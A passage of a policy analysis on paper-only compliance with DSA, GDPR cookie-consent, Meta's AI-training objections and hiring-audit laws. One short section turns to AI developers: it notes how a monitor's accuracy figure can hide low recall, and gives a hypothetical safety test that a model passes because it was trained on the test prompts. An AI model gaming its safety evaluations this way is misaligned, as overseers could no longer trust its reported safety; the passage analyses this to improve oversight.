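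YouTube reported a recall of 99.96 percent for advertisements, so it may have calculated recall in an unusual way, and Trujillo and colleagues question whether the two figures are comparable. Facebook's figures show a milder version of the problem, with accuracy that rounds to 100 percent but recall of 52 percent. If a platform published only its accuracy, the figure would be true, but readers couldn't tell how much the platform had missed.

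The common format made these problems easier to find. Earlier researchers had to match categories by hand, and *From Reports to Reality* (2025) describes how Instagram used "account terminations" in its reports but "account restrictions" in the database. Software could now catch some of the remaining errors before publication, such as YouTube's link to a PDF where the template required user numbers. Platforms also interpret some terms differently, including "partially automated", and a template can't fix that unless the Commission defines those terms.

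### What the Commission has found

The Commission has investigated some of the same companies under the DSA. Its cases concern three kinds of fault: wording (what a company's documents permit or forbid), design (how its screens and procedures work) and substance (what protection or information people get).

| Case | The Commission's objection | Where the fault lay | Status in early December 2026 |
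|---|---|---|---|
| X, verification badge | Anyone could buy "verified" status without a meaningful check | Design | Final decision and fine, which X is challenging in court |
| X, advertising repository | The public archive was not transparent enough and access was unreliable | Substance and design | Same |
| X, access for researchers | X's terms banned independent collection of public data, and its formal procedure added obstacles | Words and design | Same |
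| Meta, complaints and appeals | Users needed 11 to 20 clicks to report illegal content and could not explain their appeals | Design | Binding commitments, with no final finding of a breach |
| Meta and TikTok, access for researchers | Procedures for requesting public data were burdensome | Design | Preliminary findings, apparently unresolved |
| Meta, scam advertisements | The risk stayed largely unchanged through four yearly risk assessments | Substance | Preliminary finding |

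On December 5, 2025, the Commission found X in breach of the DSA, its first such decision against any company, as Pingen reports in *EU Fines X €120 Million in First DSA Non-Compliance Decision*. It fined X €45 million for the badge, €40 million for researcher access and €35 million for the advertising repository, according to EU Law Radar's *Commission Decision, X (formerly Twitter)*.

In all three parts of the case, X had something that looked like compliance: a badge for verified accounts, an archive of advertisements and a procedure for researchers. But the badge showed mainly that someone had paid, which made it harder for users to judge whether an account was genuine. The archive did not let outsiders examine advertising properly. The DSA bans deceptive design and requires working access, so the Commission could treat these as breaches of the text. If the law had required only a badge,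 an archive and a procedure, X might have complied.

The Commission accepted X's proposed corrective measures on July 15, 2026, according to Boursorama's *L'UE accepte des mesures correctives de X après l'amende prononcée fin 2025* (2026). That doesn't establish that researchers now get the data they need. X's challenge to the fine, which the US government supports, was still pending in late September, according to ABC News' *EU vows to defend its stand against X* (2026).

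The European Commission's case about how users report content to Meta resembles the German one. In October 2025 the Commission announced its preliminary view that Facebook and Instagram imposed unnecessary steps on people who reported illegal content and used dark patterns (deceptive interface designs). Ireland's media regulator had passed on 97 complaints from the public as part of the investigation, according to RTÉ's *EU finds Meta and TikTok in breach of transparency rules*.

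On November 30, 2026, the Commission made promises from Meta legally binding. The Brussels Times' *EU forces Meta to streamline challenges to Facebook and Instagram moderation* (2026) lists them. Meta must put the reporting tool within two clicks, fill in the post's address and the user's name automatically, and let users choose a category such as fraud instead of writing a legal explanation. It must remove "emotionally manipulative language", including prompts to consult a lawyer before reporting. People who appeal a removal will get a text box and can attach up to three files. Meta has four months to make the changes.

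Meta must also separate reports of illegal content from reports of content that breaks its own terms. In Germany, the total was misleading because users struggled to find the separate reporting route. When both routes are easy to find, keeping them separate should make the figures more informative.

The settlement gives users a better form without making them wait for a court, but it came 31 months after proceedings opened. It also leaves open whether 11 clicks broke the law, so another platform with a similar design can still argue that it complies. TikTok ended a case about advertising transparency in the same way in December 2025. Stanciuc (2026) observes in *Meta avoids EU fine with two-click content reporting* that commitments are becoming the Commission's preferred way to close DSA cases. McBarnet found a similar reluctance among British accounting regulators, who seldom used their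 strongest powers.

In *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026), the European Commission accuses Meta of failing to protect users from scam advertisements, which had appeared on European screens billions of times. Meta had identified the risk, but it remained largely unchanged across four of the yearly risk assessments that the Act requires. The Commission says Meta did not study the scammers' tactics closely enough, including AI-generated impersonations of public figures, and failed to detect fake accounts that posted scams in bulk.

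Meta can still contest the finding. If it stands, Meta produced the required assessment four times with little effect on the danger it described. That would be strong evidence of symbolic compliance, but the Commission also considers the assessments inadequate, so Meta may not have met even the formal duty.

### The platforms' replies

Meta denied in October 2025 that it had broken the DSA. It said it had changed its reporting options, appeals and data tools, and was confident that they complied with the law. TikTok said it had given almost 1,000 research teams access to data. Many researchers did get access, then, but the figure doesn't show how many others gave up or received data too poor to use.

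Scale is a better defence for short database entries, because nobody can write an individual explanation for 3.4 million decisions a day and platforms have to use codes. But scale doesn't explain why only one platform can use the field for illegal content, or why the number of YouTube's database entries is almost 30 million lower than the figure in its own report.

The complaint about legal uncertainty has more support. Google objects that the Commission has given no precise guidance on how to count users, even though user counts determine which platforms have the heaviest duties. YouTube reported 47 million monthly users in the Netherlands, which has 18 million residents, and Google suggested that its privacy protections can make it double-count people who use several devices. Yet Google also wrote that the count should not generally exceed a country's residents and businesses combined,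 which is about 26.5 million for the Netherlands. The lack of guidance may excuse an imprecise estimate, but not one so far above Google's own limit.

TikTok also raised privacy, arguing that demands to loosen its data safeguards put the DSA and the GDPR "in direct tension" and asking regulators to explain how to reconcile them. The request is reasonable because public posts can contain personal data, but it is a weaker answer to the complaint that the application procedure was burdensome.

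X's defenders object mainly on free expression grounds, and senior US officials among them have called the fine censorship. None of the three breaches concerned which posts X removed or left up, and two concerned information for the public. The objection is stronger against easier complaint forms, which may lead platforms to remove more lawful posts. The German figures support that worry, since most complaints to Twitter did not lead to a deletion. As *The EU Digital Services Act* (Wolters and Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2025) explains, the DSA tries to limit this risk with safeguards for people whose posts are removed. Meta's new appeal box is one of these safeguards.

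### Reports by AI developers

A total of AI safety incidents depends on what it includes, as Facebook's total of complaints did. California officials placed the Hugging Face attack below SB 53's reporting threshold, so the official total could be zero for a year in which that attack was the only incident. A low total might mean that models behaved well, that developers read the definition of an incident narrowly, or that employees didn't know whom to tell.

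An accuracy figure in a system card can mislead readers in the same way as YouTube's. Developers use automated monitors to look for dangerous actions among a very large number of harmless ones. If one action in 10,000 is dangerous, a monitor that flags nothing is 99.99 percent accurate. Readers need to know a monitor's recall (the share of dangerous actions it flags) and how the developer found the dangerous actions it missed.

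The methods outsiders used to expose the platforms' problems are harder to apply to AI developers. Outsiders could count the clicks on Facebook, buy a badge on X or compare two public records of the same decisions, but they can't watch a company test an unreleased model. METR and Redwood Research could examine the Hugging Face attack only because OpenAI let them. Once a model is public, outsiders can run their own tests, but usually on a version with its safeguards on, which may behave differently from the one the company uses internally.

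Researchers also had 630 million moderation decisions, enough to reveal a pattern even when many entries were wrong. An AI developer releases only a few major models a year, so statistical analysis would not detect one missing evaluation, even though it could matter a great deal.

A developer may keep a fuller record of a test, including every prompt and answer, than any platform keeps of a moderation decision, but the public sees only the system card. Large developers also send California confidential summaries of the risks from internal use of their models. Officials could compare these summaries with the system card, as Trujillo and colleagues compared the database with the platforms' reports. However, the developer writes both documents and could leave the same problem out of each.

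## Consent design: website measurements and user experiments

Researchers can test consent banners more thoroughly than moderation reports or AI system cards. They can run a program that visits thousands of websites, clicks "refuse" and checks whether the tracking stops. They can also show visitors different banners at random and count how many accept each one.

*Are cookie banners indeed compliant with the law?* (Santos, Bielova and Matte, 2019) divides the GDPR's conditions for valid consent into 22 requirements, some from legal sources and some from computer scientists' expertise. A banner can have a visible feature for each condition and still give the visitor little control.

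| Condition | What the visitor sees | How the design can defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Freely given | A choice between accepting and refusing | Accepting takes one click, while refusing takes three or costs money |
| Specific | A separate switch for each purpose | Every switch starts in the "on" position |
| Informed | The name of every company that will receive data | The list has hundreds of names and takes half an hour to read |
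| Unambiguous | A notice that continuing to browse means agreement | The site counts scrolling as consent |
| As easy to withdraw as to give | A page of privacy settings | The page is hard to find, and tracking cookies stay in place after withdrawal |

In *Circumvention by design*, Soe, Nordberg and colleagues (2020) manually examined 300 consent notices on news sites. The sites had built these notices to comply with the GDPR, but many used designs that "circumvent the intent of GDPR".

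Some of the designs in the table, such as pre-ticked boxes, plainly break the text. The number of clicks it takes to refuse has been more debatable. Regulators had to derive a rule about it from the words "freely given", and they did not all derive the same one. *A history of GDPR cookie banner compliance* (Dimova, Toubiana and colleagues, 2026) quotes Italian guidance under which a visitor's first action should be to give consent, never to refuse it. A banner with no refuse button on its first screen could therefore be a breach in France and defensible in Italy.

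### Banners in 2019

Nouwens, Liccardi and colleagues (2020), in *Dark Patterns after the GDPR*, ran a program over the 10,000 most popular websites in the UK in September 2019. It could read the banners on 680 of them, all from five leading consent management platforms, companies that sell ready-made banners. A banner passed if it met three conditions:

- the visitor had to do something clear to consent, such as clicking a button;
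- refusing everything took no more clicks than accepting everything;
- no optional box was already ticked.

Only 11.8 percent of the sites passed, and even a banner that met all three conditions could break the law in other ways. Half the sites had no button for refusing everything. About a third treated actions such as scrolling or simply arriving at the site as consent, and 56 percent ticked optional boxes in advance. Sites that named the companies receiving data listed a median of 315. Where sites described these companies, the descriptions averaged almost 8,000 words.

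Matte, Bielova and Santos (2019), in *Do Cookie Banners Respect my Choice?*, looked at what cookie banners recorded. Many European sites follow an advertising industry standard, the Transparency and Consent Framework. Their banners store the visitor's answer in the browser as a short code, which advertisers read to check whether they have permission. Of 1,426 sites, 141 (10 percent) stored a "yes" before the visitor had made any choice. In a closer test of 560 sites, 27 (5 percent) stored full consent after the visitor had refused, and 38 offered no way to refuse.

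A site that stores "yes" for someone who clicked "no" breaks the letter of the GDPR, whether through intent or faulty software. Matte and colleagues called these cases suspected violations because only a court could settle them.

### Crawls from 2025 and 2026

These figures are now several years old. *A Cross-Country Analysis of GDPR Cookie Banners* (Nouwens, Kristensen and colleagues, 2025) reports the widest recent crawl, which covered 254,148 sites across 31 countries. Two-thirds of the sites had a consent banner, but only 15 percent of those banners were minimally compliant, mostly because the others had no refuse option. The rise from 11.8 percent does not show that banners improved, since the earlier crawl covered only one country and five suppliers.

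Dimova and colleagues give better evidence of change because they followed the same websites over time, replaying archived copies of 11,364 sites from 30 countries. Among the 2,479 sites that had a detectable banner throughout, the share offering both "accept" and "reject" rose from 2.94 percent in September 2018 to 30.66 percent in September 2024.

The 2024 share is twice the 15 percent that Nouwens and colleagues found in their crawl, partly because Dimova and colleagues counted a refuse option on any screen, not just the first. Dimova and colleagues' software also overlooked about a third of the banners without a refuse option, so the true share was probably lower. But they used the same software for every year, so its errors are unlikely to explain a tenfold rise.

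A button for refusing cookies is useful only if the site then stops using them. *Navigating Cookie Consent Violations Across the Globe* (2025) tested 1,793 popular websites from eight places, using software that rejected cookies and then checked which ones each site still used. When the software visited from Ireland, 86 percent of sites used at least one cookie it had rejected. The sample included only sites with popular consent tools.

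That result seems to conflict with *A Study of GDPR Compliance under the Transparency and Consent Framework* (2024), which reviewed 2,230 sites and found that most recorded the visitor's choice properly. But a site can record a refusal correctly and still run its tracking scripts. *Navigating Cookie Consent Violations Across the Globe* attributes most ignored refusals to developers who had not properly connected the consent tool to those scripts. If so, many site owners bought a banner and never checked whether it worked, which is closer to symbolic compliance than to a scheme devised by lawyers.

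Withdrawing consent works no better. Kancherla, Bielova and colleagues (2025), in *Johnny Can't Revoke Consent Either*, gave consent on 158 of the world's most popular sites and then tried to withdraw it. On about a fifth of the sites, it took two or more steps to find where to withdraw, although the accept button had appeared without any. Of 120 sites they checked for advertising and analytics cookies, 69 kept them after withdrawal. In a separate group of 136 sites that had reported the visitor's consent to other companies, 101 did not report the withdrawal.

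### What happens when the design changes

*(Un)informed Consent* (Utz, Degeling and colleagues, 2019) reports three experiments on a German shopping website, run between November 2018 and March 2019 with 82,890 visitors in total. The visitors did not know at first that they were in a study, so they behaved as they would on any other site.

In the second experiment, 36,530 visitors each saw one of nine notices. Two of the notices listed the same categories of cookies, and the only difference was whether the boxes were already ticked. Among visitors who either accepted or refused everything, the results were:

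| Starting position of the boxes | Visitors | Accepted everything |
|---|---|---|
| Ticked | 1,380 | 83.55 percent |
| Not ticked | 1,239 | 0.16 percent, or two people |

These percentages leave out the many visitors who ignored the notice or chose only some categories. Among all visitors who saw a notice with ticked boxes, about 30 percent of mobile users and 10 percent of desktop users accepted everything. With unticked boxes, fewer than 0.1 percent did. Cookiebot, which sells banners, gave Utz and colleagues records of about three million decisions on 2,000 other websites. The records showed a similar gap, with 98.84 percent for ticked boxes and 5.59 percent for unticked ones, although Cookiebot had not assigned the designs at random.

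Most visitors kept whichever setting they found, so a ticked box is poor evidence of agreement, and neither 84 percent nor 0.16 percent is a good estimate of how many people want tracking. When the notice had equally prominent "accept" and "decline" buttons instead, more visitors accepted than declined, so some people who don't mind cookies evidently won't tick boxes to allow them.

In Utz and colleagues' first experiment, 37 percent of visitors interacted with a notice in the bottom left corner, compared with 3 percent for a bar across the top. Changing the wording from "cookies" to "your data" had only a small effect. The researchers also asked visitors what they thought would happen if they clicked "decline", and 28 of the 94 who answered expected to lose access to the website. Only a small fraction of visitors took the survey, but the answers suggest that even a clear refuse button can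 seem risky.

In a 2020 study, Nouwens and colleagues tested how removing the "reject all" button from the first screen of a consent notice affects acceptance. Forty people in the United States used a browser extension that added consent notices to the websites they normally visited. Each person saw every design several times, in an order that varied between participants. Removing the button raised acceptance by 22 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval 15 to 29) when the notice blocked the page and by 23 points when it was a banner. Blocking the page did not itself affect whether people accepted.

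Showing more detail on the first screen lowered acceptance by 9 points when the notice listed purposes, by 20 when it listed companies and by 12 when it listed both. Participants rarely looked past the first screen, which accounted for 93 percent of their interactions. Eleven people said afterwards that their answers did not match their ideal privacy settings.

The participants were mostly young and university-educated, and they lived in places outside the EU where people see fewer banners. The exact figure of 22 points may not apply to Europeans. The direction of the effect is more certain than its size, because each person was compared with themselves.

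### Why both kinds of study are needed

A crawl of websites can measure how common a design is but not how it affects people, because sites that hide refusal differ in other ways from those that don't. For example, a gossip site may hide its refuse button and also attract readers who accept everything, and a crawl can't separate these two explanations for a high consent rate. An experiment avoids this problem by assigning designs at random or showing all of them to the same people, but an experiment at one German shop or with 40 Americans can't measure how common a design is across Europe.

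The crawl and the experiment together can give a rough idea of how many consents result from banner design. Suppose people answer 100,000 banners that have no refuse button on the first screen, and removing the button raises acceptance by 22 percentage points. About 22,000 of the recorded consents would then exist only because the button was missing. The first number would come from the crawl and the second from the experiment, and the estimate assumes that visitors to the crawled sites behave like the experiment's participants.

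The GDPR requires consent to be specific, but in the study by Nouwens and colleagues, people consented to a particular selection of purposes or companies in only 1.3 percent of answers. *Ban Cookie Banners* (Klonick 2025) argues that banners make surveillance seem normal without informing people or giving them power. On that view, even a website with a lawful banner fails to achieve the law's purpose, and the rule is at fault. But design made a large difference in both experiments, so the choice means something to at least some people.

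### From ticked boxes to the refuse button

The best-known ruling on pre-ticked boxes concerned Planet49, a company that ran an online lottery in Germany. Entrants had to untick a box to refuse advertising cookies. On October 1, 2019, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that this was not valid consent, because someone who leaves a box ticked may never have read the text beside it. The court applied the same reasoning to the data protection law that preceded the GDPR, so the practice had been unlawful for years. The crawl that found ticked boxes on 56 percent of UK sites took place the month before the ruling.

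A website could satisfy the ruling on ticked boxes by unticking them and moving them behind an "options" button, while leaving "accept all" on the first screen. This design relied instead on people rarely going beyond the first screen.

On December 31, 2021, France's data protection authority, the CNIL, fined Google €150 million and Facebook €60 million because accepting cookies took one click and refusing them took several. It also gave both companies three months to make refusal as easy as acceptance in France. According to Dimova and colleagues, Google changed its banner throughout the EU, and Meta, Facebook's owner, made similar changes outside France. Neither company had to extend the change beyond France, so a ruling doesn't always lead firms to look for another loophole.

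Researchers disagree about whether other websites followed. Dimova and colleagues report that 16 percent more French sites complied in March 2022 and another 22 percent by September. They saw no comparable increase after the CNIL published its recommendation in 2020, or when its grace period ended in March 2021. In their 2025 crawl, Nouwens and colleagues found little evidence that fines or guidance had affected compliance.

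The difference may arise because Nouwens and colleagues compared countries. If a French fine leads Google to change its banner everywhere, countries that fined nobody improve too, so the fine seems to have had no effect. Slovakia fits this explanation. Dimova and colleagues found no cookie cases or guidance there, yet 43 percent of its banners had a refuse option by 2024. Across 23 countries, they found that compliance correlated with the number of enforcement cases (0.42) and more strongly with the existence of official guidance (0.62). But this may be because active regulators are more common in countries that already care about privacy.

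The timing in France is stronger evidence than these correlations, though banners across the EU also improved in 2022. One of the paper's authors works for the CNIL, which has an interest in showing that its fines work. Complaints from private groups also seem to have helped. In May 2021 noyb, an Austrian privacy organisation, complained to 500 websites that used banners from the supplier OneTrust, and 42 percent had fixed problems by August.

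Large fines do not always change what other websites do. South Korea, like Europe, requires opt-in consent, and in September 2022 its privacy regulator fined Google and Meta about 100 billion won in total for tracking users for advertising without valid consent. Yet Help Net Security's *GDPR works, but only where someone enforces it* reports that about 76 percent of the most popular Korean sites connect to at least one tracker, and only 1.8 percent show a cookie banner. Korea and Europe differ in many ways, so comparing them cannot explain these figures.

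### Pay or consent

As regulators stopped accepting pre-ticked boxes and implied consent, more websites began to claim a "legitimate interest" in using data, a legal ground that does not require consent (Nouwens et al., 2025). More also began to offer users a choice between accepting tracking and paying, which was common mainly in Germany until Meta adopted it.

Meta had first tried other legal grounds for personalised advertising. It argued that the advertising was part of its contract with users, and after regulators rejected that, it claimed a legitimate interest. In July 2023 the Court of Justice ruled that this interest could not justify the advertising without consent, and that people who refused must be able to use an equivalent service, "if necessary for an appropriate fee".

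In November 2023 Meta made European users of Facebook and Instagram choose between accepting personalised advertising and paying for a version without advertisements, at €9.99 a month on the web or €12.99 in the phone apps. Meta could plausibly argue from the wording of the judgment that this was lawful.

noyb complained that the fee made refusal unrealistic. Meta planned to add €8 a month for a second account in the apps, so someone with both a Facebook and an Instagram account would pay €20.99 a month, or €251.88 a year. noyb filed a second complaint about withdrawal. A user could consent with one click, but someone who changed their mind had to buy a subscription or leave.

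In April 2024 the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's data protection authorities, issued an opinion that large online platforms could not, in most cases, obtain valid consent by offering users only a choice between tracking and a fee. It recommended a third option that was free and had no behavioural advertising. The opinion did not ban fees, and it left national authorities to judge each case.

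The European Commission pursued Meta under a different law, the Digital Markets Act, which regulates the largest platforms, or "gatekeepers". A gatekeeper must get a user's consent before combining their personal data from different services, and must offer people who refuse a less personalised but equivalent version. In April 2025 the Commission fined Meta €200 million, roughly 0.1 percent of its 2024 revenue, for failing to offer such a version between March and November 2024. The Act also prohibits circumvention, but the Commission relied on the consent rule itself.

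In November 2024, Meta had cut its subscription price to €5.99 on the web and €7.99 in the apps, and added a free option with less personalised advertisements, some of which users could not skip for several seconds. The Board had recommended a free third option. But the interruptions gave people a reason to return to full tracking, just as extra clicks on a banner do.

The Commission did not accept that this settled the matter and warned Meta that it could face daily fines. In December 2025 it announced that Meta had agreed to let users choose between sharing all their data for fully personalised advertisements and sharing less data for less personalised ones. Meta was to introduce the choice in January 2026, and the Commission would then collect evidence on how it worked. Meta has challenged the fine in the EU's General Court.

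The Commission found that Meta broke the text of the Digital Markets Act during the period covered by the fine. The original offer fits letter-of-the-law compliance better under the GDPR, because Meta could point to the court's words about a fee, while a high enough price would leave most people without a real choice. It is difficult to tell from the number who paid whether €9.99 was that high, since people may decline to subscribe because they can't afford it, don't mind the tracking, or don't trust Meta to stop.

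### The argument for charging

Advertising funds services that many people use for free, and personalised advertisements usually earn more than others. If every user could refuse tracking without paying, some publishers would lose much of their income. A fee gives people who dislike tracking another way to pay for the service. It may even protect them better than an ordinary consent banner, because many sites keep using cookies after users refuse them.

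Newspapers in Germany and Austria offered this choice years before Meta did. A reader who dislikes one newspaper's terms can read another. Switching is harder on Facebook, where a person who leaves loses contact with people who stay. This difference supports the Board's decision to limit its opinion to large platforms.

Regulators outside the EU have also accepted the model. The UK's Information Commissioner published guidance in January 2025 that allows a company to charge if people can still choose freely. Under the guidance, the regulator considers whether the fee is appropriate, whether the paid and free services are equivalent, and how much power the company has over its users. In September 2025 Meta announced a British subscription at £2.99 a month on the web, about half its EU price, and the regulator welcomed it.

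A fee for refusing tracking can seem fair on one website but add up to too much when many sites charge one. If someone uses 20 sites and each charges €3 a month, refusing tracking on all of them costs €720 a year. Few people would pay that, even if they thought each fee was reasonable. Regulators who examine one company at a time may therefore approve every fee and still end up with a system in which only wealthier people can refuse.

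### Objecting to AI training

Meta chose a different legal ground when it wanted to train AI models on Europeans' posts. In 2024 it told users that it would rely on its legitimate interest from June 26, so it did not need their consent. Users who did not want their posts used for training had to object.

On its objection form, Meta asked users to explain how the use of their data affected them. This followed the wording of the GDPR, which gives people a right to object "on grounds relating to" their particular situation. But it made the right harder to use, because a person who simply didn't want their photographs and posts in a training set might not have known what to write.

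noyb filed complaints in 11 countries in June 2024, objecting both to the form and to the lack of consent. Meta paused its plans that month at the request of Ireland's data protection authority, which supervises it in the EU. In December the European Data Protection Board concluded that a legitimate interest could sometimes justify training an AI model, depending on the circumstances. It listed an unconditional right to opt out among the measures that could protect people.

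Meta returned with a revised plan in April 2025. Starting on May 27, it would train on adults' public posts and comments and on people's conversations with its AI assistant, but not on private messages with friends and family. Meta notified users, and the new form no longer required them to give a reason. Ireland's authority said Meta had made the form easier to use and given people more notice.

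A consumer organisation in the German state of North Rhine-Westphalia asked the Higher Regional Court in Cologne to stop Meta's training on users' posts. The court refused on May 23, 2025. In its preliminary view, Meta had a legitimate interest that it could not achieve as well by less intrusive means. The court gave weight to the posts already being public and to users being able to object or make their posts private.

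The court also found no breach of the Digital Markets Act. Meta planned to put data from Facebook and Instagram into the same training set, but it would not link one person's data across the two services, so the court did not consider this "combining" data. That reading fits a rule against building profiles of individuals, but it fits less well with the Act's aim of limiting the advantage gatekeepers gain over competitors by accumulating data. Pooled posts can help train a better model even if nobody links them by person.

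An objection form works much like a ticked box, since Meta may use the data of anyone who does nothing. The German shopping experiment suggests that most people will leave such a setting alone, whatever they think of it, so a low number of objections would be weak evidence that Europeans approve. The legal ground Meta chose requires a fair balance of interests and a right to object that people can use, rather than the approval required by the consent rule. The change between the 2024 and 2025 forms therefore matters, as does when people object. Someone who objects after training has begun can keep their data out of future models, but Meta can't easily remove it from a model already trained on it.

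The Cologne ruling was made in urgent proceedings and did not finally settle whether the training was lawful. In August 2025 another German court, in Schleswig-Holstein, refused a similar request from the Dutch foundation SOMI because the case was not urgent enough. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed amending the GDPR to confirm that companies may rely on a legitimate interest to develop AI, and to give people an unconditional right to object.

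## Whether audits detect compliance on paper

An outsider needs an AI developer's cooperation or a legal right of access to inspect its internal tests or unreleased models, whereas researchers needed no permission to click "refuse" on thousands of websites. An audit is the usual way to arrange that access. How much the public learns from it depends on what the auditor checks.

Auditors can check whether a company has the required document, whether it did what the document describes, and whether the result serves the rule's purpose. Suppose a developer promises in its safety framework to send each model 500 dangerous requests before release, and to hold the model back unless it refuses at least 95 percent of them. The auditor finds the framework on the company's website, and the logs show that staff sent all 500 requests and the model refused 490, or 98 percent. The developer passes the first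 two checks.

But the company has used the same 500 requests for two years, and its engineers have trained the model on similar ones. When someone rewords the requests, the model refuses only 300 of them. An auditor who read only the logs would miss this and give the company a clean report. To find it, the auditor would need access to the model, some knowledge of how people misuse models, and a mandate to look beyond the company's own test.

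### New York City's audits of hiring software

New York City's Local Law 144 has required audits of hiring software since July 2023. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP), which enforces the law, explains in *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)* that an employer may not use such a tool unless it has had a bias audit within the past year, information about the audit is public, and candidates have received certain notices. Penalties run from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day.

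The auditor compares how often the software selects people of different sexes and races. If 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women advance, the women's "impact ratio" is 0.4 divided by 0.5, or 0.8. US federal agencies generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of a discriminatory effect, though this is a rule of thumb. Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a very low ratio and keep using the software.

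The law covers only software that "substantially assists or replaces" human judgement. The city's rules define this as relying on the software's output alone, giving it more weight than any other factor, or using it to overrule other conclusions. Whether an employer needs an audit therefore depends on how it uses the software, and each employer decides for itself whether it is covered. An employer could record a recruiter's opinion as the weightier factor and claim that the law does not apply, much like the lender with a human "veneer" that Yew and colleagues described under the EU AI Act.

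For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 students posed as job seekers in late 2023 and searched the websites of 391 employers, spending up to half an hour on each. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. The 267 employers with open jobs in New York City accounted for 14 of the reports and 12 of the notices. The sample came mainly from employers that hire Cornell University students, so it is weaker evidence about employers of low-paid workers.

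The missing reports do not prove that anyone broke the law. An employer whose report can't be found might not use the software, might have decided its software falls outside the definition, or might have hidden the report in an obscure part of its website. The researchers call this "null compliance", because an outsider can count the employers that comply but not the ones that don't. Of 26 employers that answered a follow-up survey, 23 said the law did not apply to them.

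Some employers also seem to have paid for audits and then kept them private. Several auditors said so in interviews for a companion study, Groves, Metcalf and colleagues' *Auditing Work* (2024). An employer's lawyer might well recommend this, since a published ratio below 0.8 could help a rejected applicant sue for discrimination. The published results are consistent with employers withholding low ratios. Only nine of the 386 ratios collected for *Null Compliance* were below 0.8, whereas auditors told the interviewers that many, perhaps most, tools on the market would fall below that level.

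Groves and colleagues interviewed 17 experts and practitioners and concluded that industry lobbying had narrowed the definition of a covered tool until most companies considered theirs exempt. Auditors also struggled to get data, because employers hire them but software vendors usually hold the records. According to *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024), the rules largely leave auditors to decide how to get access to the software, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it.

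### What the published audits contained

For *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) spent hundreds of hours collecting the 116 audits they could find up to November 2024. Some of the problems they found were breaches of the rules, but many audits complied and still revealed little about discrimination.

The law lets auditors use "test data" when an employer has too few real applicants. About 16 percent of the audit reports relied on test data. In at least one, the auditor generated applicants' scores with a random-number function, so the audit didn't measure how the software treats real people. Auditors may also pool data from several employers that use the same software. An employer can therefore post an audit that includes little or no data from its own hiring.

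In 83 percent of the audits, some applicants' race or sex was missing. Including these applicants could change the impact ratio considerably. Suppose that in the earlier example, 50 more women applied without stating their sex. If none advanced, the women's selection rate would be 40 out of 150, or 27 percent, and their impact ratio would be 0.53 instead of 0.8. If all 50 advanced, the ratio would be 1.2.

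Gerchick and colleagues calculated the same kind of range for audits that disclosed how many applicants had missing data. They found that 70 percent of the ratios could have been below 0.8 if the worst case held for every group, which is unlikely. The share fell to 28 percent when they assumed that the missing applicants had the same mix of race and sex as the others.

Despite these gaps, some companies made broad claims about their audit results. One vendor wrote that its audit had ensured its screening features were "not influenced by any biases". The published version of that audit did not appear to give the number of applicants in each group.

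### The city's own checks

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of how New York City had enforced Local Law 144, its AI hiring law, from July 2023 to June 2025. The city had examined 32 companies' published audits and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026).

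The city relied on complaints to find violations, but when the Comptroller's office made test calls about hiring software to the city's telephone hotline, 75 percent never reached the department. Many applicants would not have known they had anything to complain about. The department had particular trouble identifying violations when employers did not disclose their use of AI, according to the Comptroller's summary, reposted by 100percentbronx (2025). The department agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations, including interviews and demonstrations of the software where appropriate.

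A demonstration could reveal how much weight recruiters give a score, which no published audit shows. Local Law 144 would still set no minimum impact ratio. The law mostly establishes whether a document exists, and only for employers that admit the law applies to them.

### Yearly audits under the Digital Services Act

The EU's Digital Services Act requires auditors to judge whether the largest platforms meet each of their duties under the Act, including the duty to take effective measures against the risks they identify. The platforms must give the auditors access to their data and premises.

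Each platform chooses and pays its auditor, which creates a conflict of interest that the Act tries to limit. The auditor may not have sold the platform other services connected with the audited matters in the previous year, may not audit it for more than ten years in a row, and may not accept a fee that depends on the result. Large accounting and consulting firms did much of the work in the first round. EY audited Meta and Google, KPMG audited TikTok, and FTI Consulting audited X.

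Auditors can give a "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative" opinion. The platforms published the first reports in late November 2024, and several ended in a negative overall opinion. This is some evidence against the view that auditors approve whatever a paying client does. But under the Commission's detailed rules, failing one duty makes the overall opinion negative. A platform that meets 79 of 80 duties gets the same overall opinion as one that meets ten, so readers have to look at the opinions on individual duties.

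Those opinions depend on the auditor's benchmarks. Many of the duties use words such as "diligent" or "effective", and the Commission's rules require the platform to supply the benchmarks it uses to monitor its own compliance. An auditor who accepts those benchmarks learns only whether the platform met its own interpretation of the law. Edelman's theory of legal endogeneity predicts this result.

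Before the first audit reports came out, Terzis, Veale and Gaumann (2024) warned in *Law and the Emerging Political Economy of Algorithmic Audits* that traditional audit firms would standardise the work, subcontract parts of it and finish it on tight timelines, leaving little room for the more searching methods that researchers had developed. They had studied the legislation, companies' responses to official consultations and the services that audit firms advertised.

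The Commission's case against Meta over persistent scam advertisements suggests the warning deserves attention. The audit duty applied to Meta for most of the period in question and evidently did not solve the problem the Commission describes. The auditors may still have found the problem, since a platform can receive a critical opinion and do little about it. The platform must respond to the auditor's recommendations, but it can explain why it has not followed them.

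### The Gujarat experiment

In New York and Brussels, it is hard to tell whether auditors would report differently if their clients did not choose and pay them. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) reports a test of this in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, the state had required many polluting factories to hire an outside auditor every year to measure their air and water pollution and report to the state regulator. An auditor who reported a violation risked losing the client to a more lenient competitor.

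The researchers worked with the regulator on a two-year experiment with 473 factories around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. They left about half of the factories under the existing system and changed the rules for the other 233, chosen at random:

1. The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random, so the factory could not choose a lenient one.
2. A central fund paid the auditor a fixed fee, high enough to cover the cost of a proper audit.
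3. Staff from engineering colleges repeated a random sample of the measurements soon after the auditor's visit. These are called back-checks.
4. In the second year, auditors whose reports matched the back-checks more closely earned more.

The researchers also took their own measurements at factories under the old system and found that 59 percent exceeded the limit for particulate matter, while auditors had reported only 7 percent. A suspicious number of the auditors' readings fell just below the legal limit.

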